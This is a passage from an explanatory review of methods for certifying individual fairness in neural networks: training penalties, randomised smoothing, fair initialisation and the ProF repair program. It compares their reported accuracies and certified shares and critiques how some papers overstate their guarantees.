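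The penalty nevertheless worked well in their experiments. For the rule that only sensitive features may differ, they report these accuracies and shares of category combinations certified as fair:

| Data | No penalty | Global penalty | Local penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.55%, certified 1.77% | 82.33%, certified 97.86% | 83.25%, certified 95.31% |
| German credit | 75.30%, certified 14.81% | 72.66%, certified 92.59% | 69.66%, certified 82.71% |
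| COMPAS | 68.30%, certified 47.22% | 65.08%, certified 100% | 63.82%, certified 100% |
| Law students | 87.60%, certified 34.16% | 84.90%, certified 70.10% | 86.69%, certified 86.45% |

Perhaps limiting the range of outputs first removes weak influences on the score, which often include those of the sensitive features. The networks didn't become constant. On Adult, the global penalty lowered the share of people predicted to have a high income only from 20.8% to 18.1%.

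Too large a penalty does push a network in that direction. In a test on German credit that also allowed small differences in numerical features, with λ = 0.01, 95.06% of the combinations were certified and accuracy was 73.0%. Raising λ to 0.05 increased the certified share to 100% but reduced accuracy to 66.3%.

The guarantee comes from the verifier that runs after training, not from the penalty. It applies only to people in certified combinations, but it holds for all of them, whatever their numerical features.

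Fu and colleagues claim that REGLO does better on German credit. They say that random sampling of pairs finds counterexamples in 4.94% and 13.59% of cases for networks trained with CertiFair, compared with 0.0% for a network repaired with REGLO. But Khedr and Shoukry certified 95.06% and 86.41% of the category combinations in their test with small numerical differences, which leaves exactly 4.94% and 13.59% uncertified. The CertiFair figures are therefore almost certainly these uncertified shares, measured under a stricter rule, and not shares of sampled pairs. Fu and colleagues also seem to have swapped the two penalties. The comparison doesn't show which method produces fairer networks.

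### Adding noise to the input

In *Individual Fairness Revisited* (2020), Yeom and Fredrikson change how the network makes predictions without changing its weights. They adapt randomised smoothing to output a probability distribution, in which each class's probability is the share of noisy copies of the input that the network assigns to that class.

This limits unfairness because the noisy versions of two similar people's inputs overlap, and the network gives the same answer whenever the noisy inputs are the same. The two output distributions therefore differ by no more than the two distributions of noisy inputs, as measured by total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event). This bound depends only on the noisy inputs, so it holds for every network.

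For example, suppose a classifier accepts applicants with x₁ ≥ 0.5, and we add noise to x₁ that is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. An applicant's probability of acceptance is then x₁. Two applicants whose x₁ values differ by 0.1 have probabilities that differ by 0.1, which meets Dwork and colleagues' condition if distance is measured by x₁.

Smoothing for robustness certifies a different radius at each input, depending on how clearly one class outscores the others there. *Individual Fairness Revisited* instead imposes the same condition at every input and proves it for any given distance metric between people. This is the broadest guarantee among the methods here, and it needs no verifier.

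However, the smoothed classifier gives probabilities rather than decisions. The applicant at 0.6, whom the original classifier always accepted, is now rejected 40% of the time. As with Dwork and colleagues' lottery, a fixed cut-off would bring back the sharp boundary. If the distance between two people who differ only in gender is zero, their noisy inputs must also have the same distribution. Replacing everyone's gender with a coin flip is one way to do this, but it is little different from deleting gender.

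Smoothing also makes each prediction slower, an objection Fu and colleagues raise. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, the lender may have to run the network nearly 10,000 times for one applicant. The estimate still has a small error, which the exact guarantee doesn't include.

### Starting fair and trying to stay fair

*Correct-By-Construction*, published in 2025, claims to guarantee the feature-change form of fairness for the whole input set through training alone. The idea is to start with a provably fair network and make only updates that preserve fairness.

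Finding a fair starting point is easy. The paper suggests giving each parameter a tiny random value, such as e⁻¹⁰ or −e⁻¹⁰ (about ±0.000045). By the last layer of a six-layer network, the input's effect is so small that the layer's constant term decides the class, so everyone gets the same class. Fairify proved all six starting networks fair in 2 to 38 minutes each. The one for Adult was 75.4% accurate, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

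During training, the method sometimes replaces a person's sensitive value with another value picked at random. With two genders, it keeps the true one with probability e^γ/(e^γ + 1), so when γ = 0 both genders are equally likely to be recorded. The method sets γ so that, on average, the updates don't favour any sensitive value.

The main theorem establishes only that an updated network is fair on average, and a further bound limits the probability of large deviations. A later proposition nevertheless describes the result as guaranteed. Even a small deviation can violate the property. Suppose a network's score is income plus w times gender, and random variation in one batch moves w from 0 to 0.001. Changing an applicant's gender would then change the decision at some incomes just below the cut-off. If income can take any value in a range, any nonzero w violates the property.

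The argument also assumes that people who differ only in sensitive features start with equal scores, whereas Fairify checks only that they have the same class.

The experiments can't fill this gap, because they don't run Fairify on the trained networks. They change the sensitive feature for each person in the test data and check whether the prediction changes. No prediction changed in any of nine tests across six datasets. With ordinary training, the share of people whose prediction stayed the same ranged from 25.6% for law students to 96.8% for Adult. But the German credit test set has only 200 people, so even if they are a random sample, finding no violations is compatible with up to about 1.5% of similar applicants being treated unfairly.

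The method reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the data. On Adult, the resulting network was about 83.2% accurate, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training, and training took only 2% longer. On COMPAS, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. On German credit, neither the method nor ordinary training produced a network more accurate than the untrained starting network.

The proof covers all inputs for the starting networks, but the trained ones were only tested on samples. Fixing the sensitive input at one value for everyone after training would provide the missing guarantee. If the network has learned to ignore that input, its accuracy should hardly change.

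### Repairing a network around a hundred people

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) set a narrower goal in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. Their program, ProF, takes 100 people from the training data and changes the network so that each gets the same class for every value of their sensitive features.

For each person, ProF first computes a box that contains the last hidden layer's values for all versions of that person. It then adjusts the earlier layers with 200 steps of gradient descent to shrink these boxes, using up to 500 training examples to preserve accuracy. If a box shrank to a point, the last layer would receive the same values for every version of that person and so produce the same output.

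The boxes usually don't shrink that far, so ProF then changes the last layer. It searches for the smallest change that makes each person's score either non-negative for all versions or negative for all versions. The optimization problem has one 0-1 variable per person to encode which of the two applies, however large the network is.

ProF can change the weights less when it has tighter bounds on the hidden values. In one of the paper's examples, the output is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are ReLU units that can each reach 14 but whose sum never exceeds 16. Reducing both weights from 0.1 to 0.0625 would be enough to keep the output from going below zero. A method that uses only the separate ranges has to allow for a sum of 28, so it cuts the weights to 0.036. ProF tracks how h₁ and h₂ depend on the inputs and gets a limit of 19.6 for the sum, so it only has to cut the weights to 0.051.

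The condition multiplies unknown weights by unknown hidden values, which a mixed-integer linear program can't handle. So ProF replaces the search for the lowest score with its dual, an equivalent maximisation without the hidden values.

As with REGLO, setting all the last layer's weights to zero satisfies every constraint, so a solution always exists but may be useless.

Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies, with one sensitive feature at a time. They compared it with three other methods. FLIP retrains the network on copies of people with altered sensitive values, CARE adjusts units that a causal analysis blames for the bias, and GRFT retrains the network to bring the outputs for unfairly treated pairs closer together. These are the average shares of inputs whose class changed with a sensitive feature:

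| | Original | FLIP | CARE | GRFT | ProF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people used for repair | 9.22% | 3.56% | 3.33% | 2.78% | 0% |
| Everyone in the dataset | 10.56% | 4.13% | 4.54% | 3.02% | 0.43% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.90% | 3.49% | 1.31% | 0.33% |
| Accuracy | 79.1% | 77.3% | 76.8% | 75.8% | 76.9% |

Only the zero in the first row is proven. The paper's headline figure of 95.93% is the relative reduction in the second row, from 10.56% to 0.43%, not the share of people proven to be treated fairly. When the sensitive feature was race, 1.48% of the people in Adult, more than 700, still had a prediction that depended on it.

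The proof also covers few inputs when only gender may differ. If gender has two values, anyone could check the 100 people by running the network 200 times. ProF's contribution is finding weights that pass this check, which the other methods often failed to do. The proof covers more when Ma and colleagues also let a non-sensitive feature differ slightly, such as weekly working hours by one hour. ProF again removed all the unfairness around the 100 people, and the average share for random inputs fell from 7.69% to 0.59%.

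On German credit, the repaired networks showed no unfairness in any of these tests, but accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.7%. Calling every applicant a good risk would again achieve about the same accuracy, so these networks may have come to give nearly every applicant the same output.

Testing on random inputs can also miss unfairness that a deliberate search would find. Ma and colleagues ran four programs that search for unfairly treated people. On average, these found 5% to 16% as many in the repaired networks as in the originals. But for race on Adult, one program still found 74% as many, although the share of random inputs treated unfairly had fallen by nearly half, from 0.53% to 0.30%.
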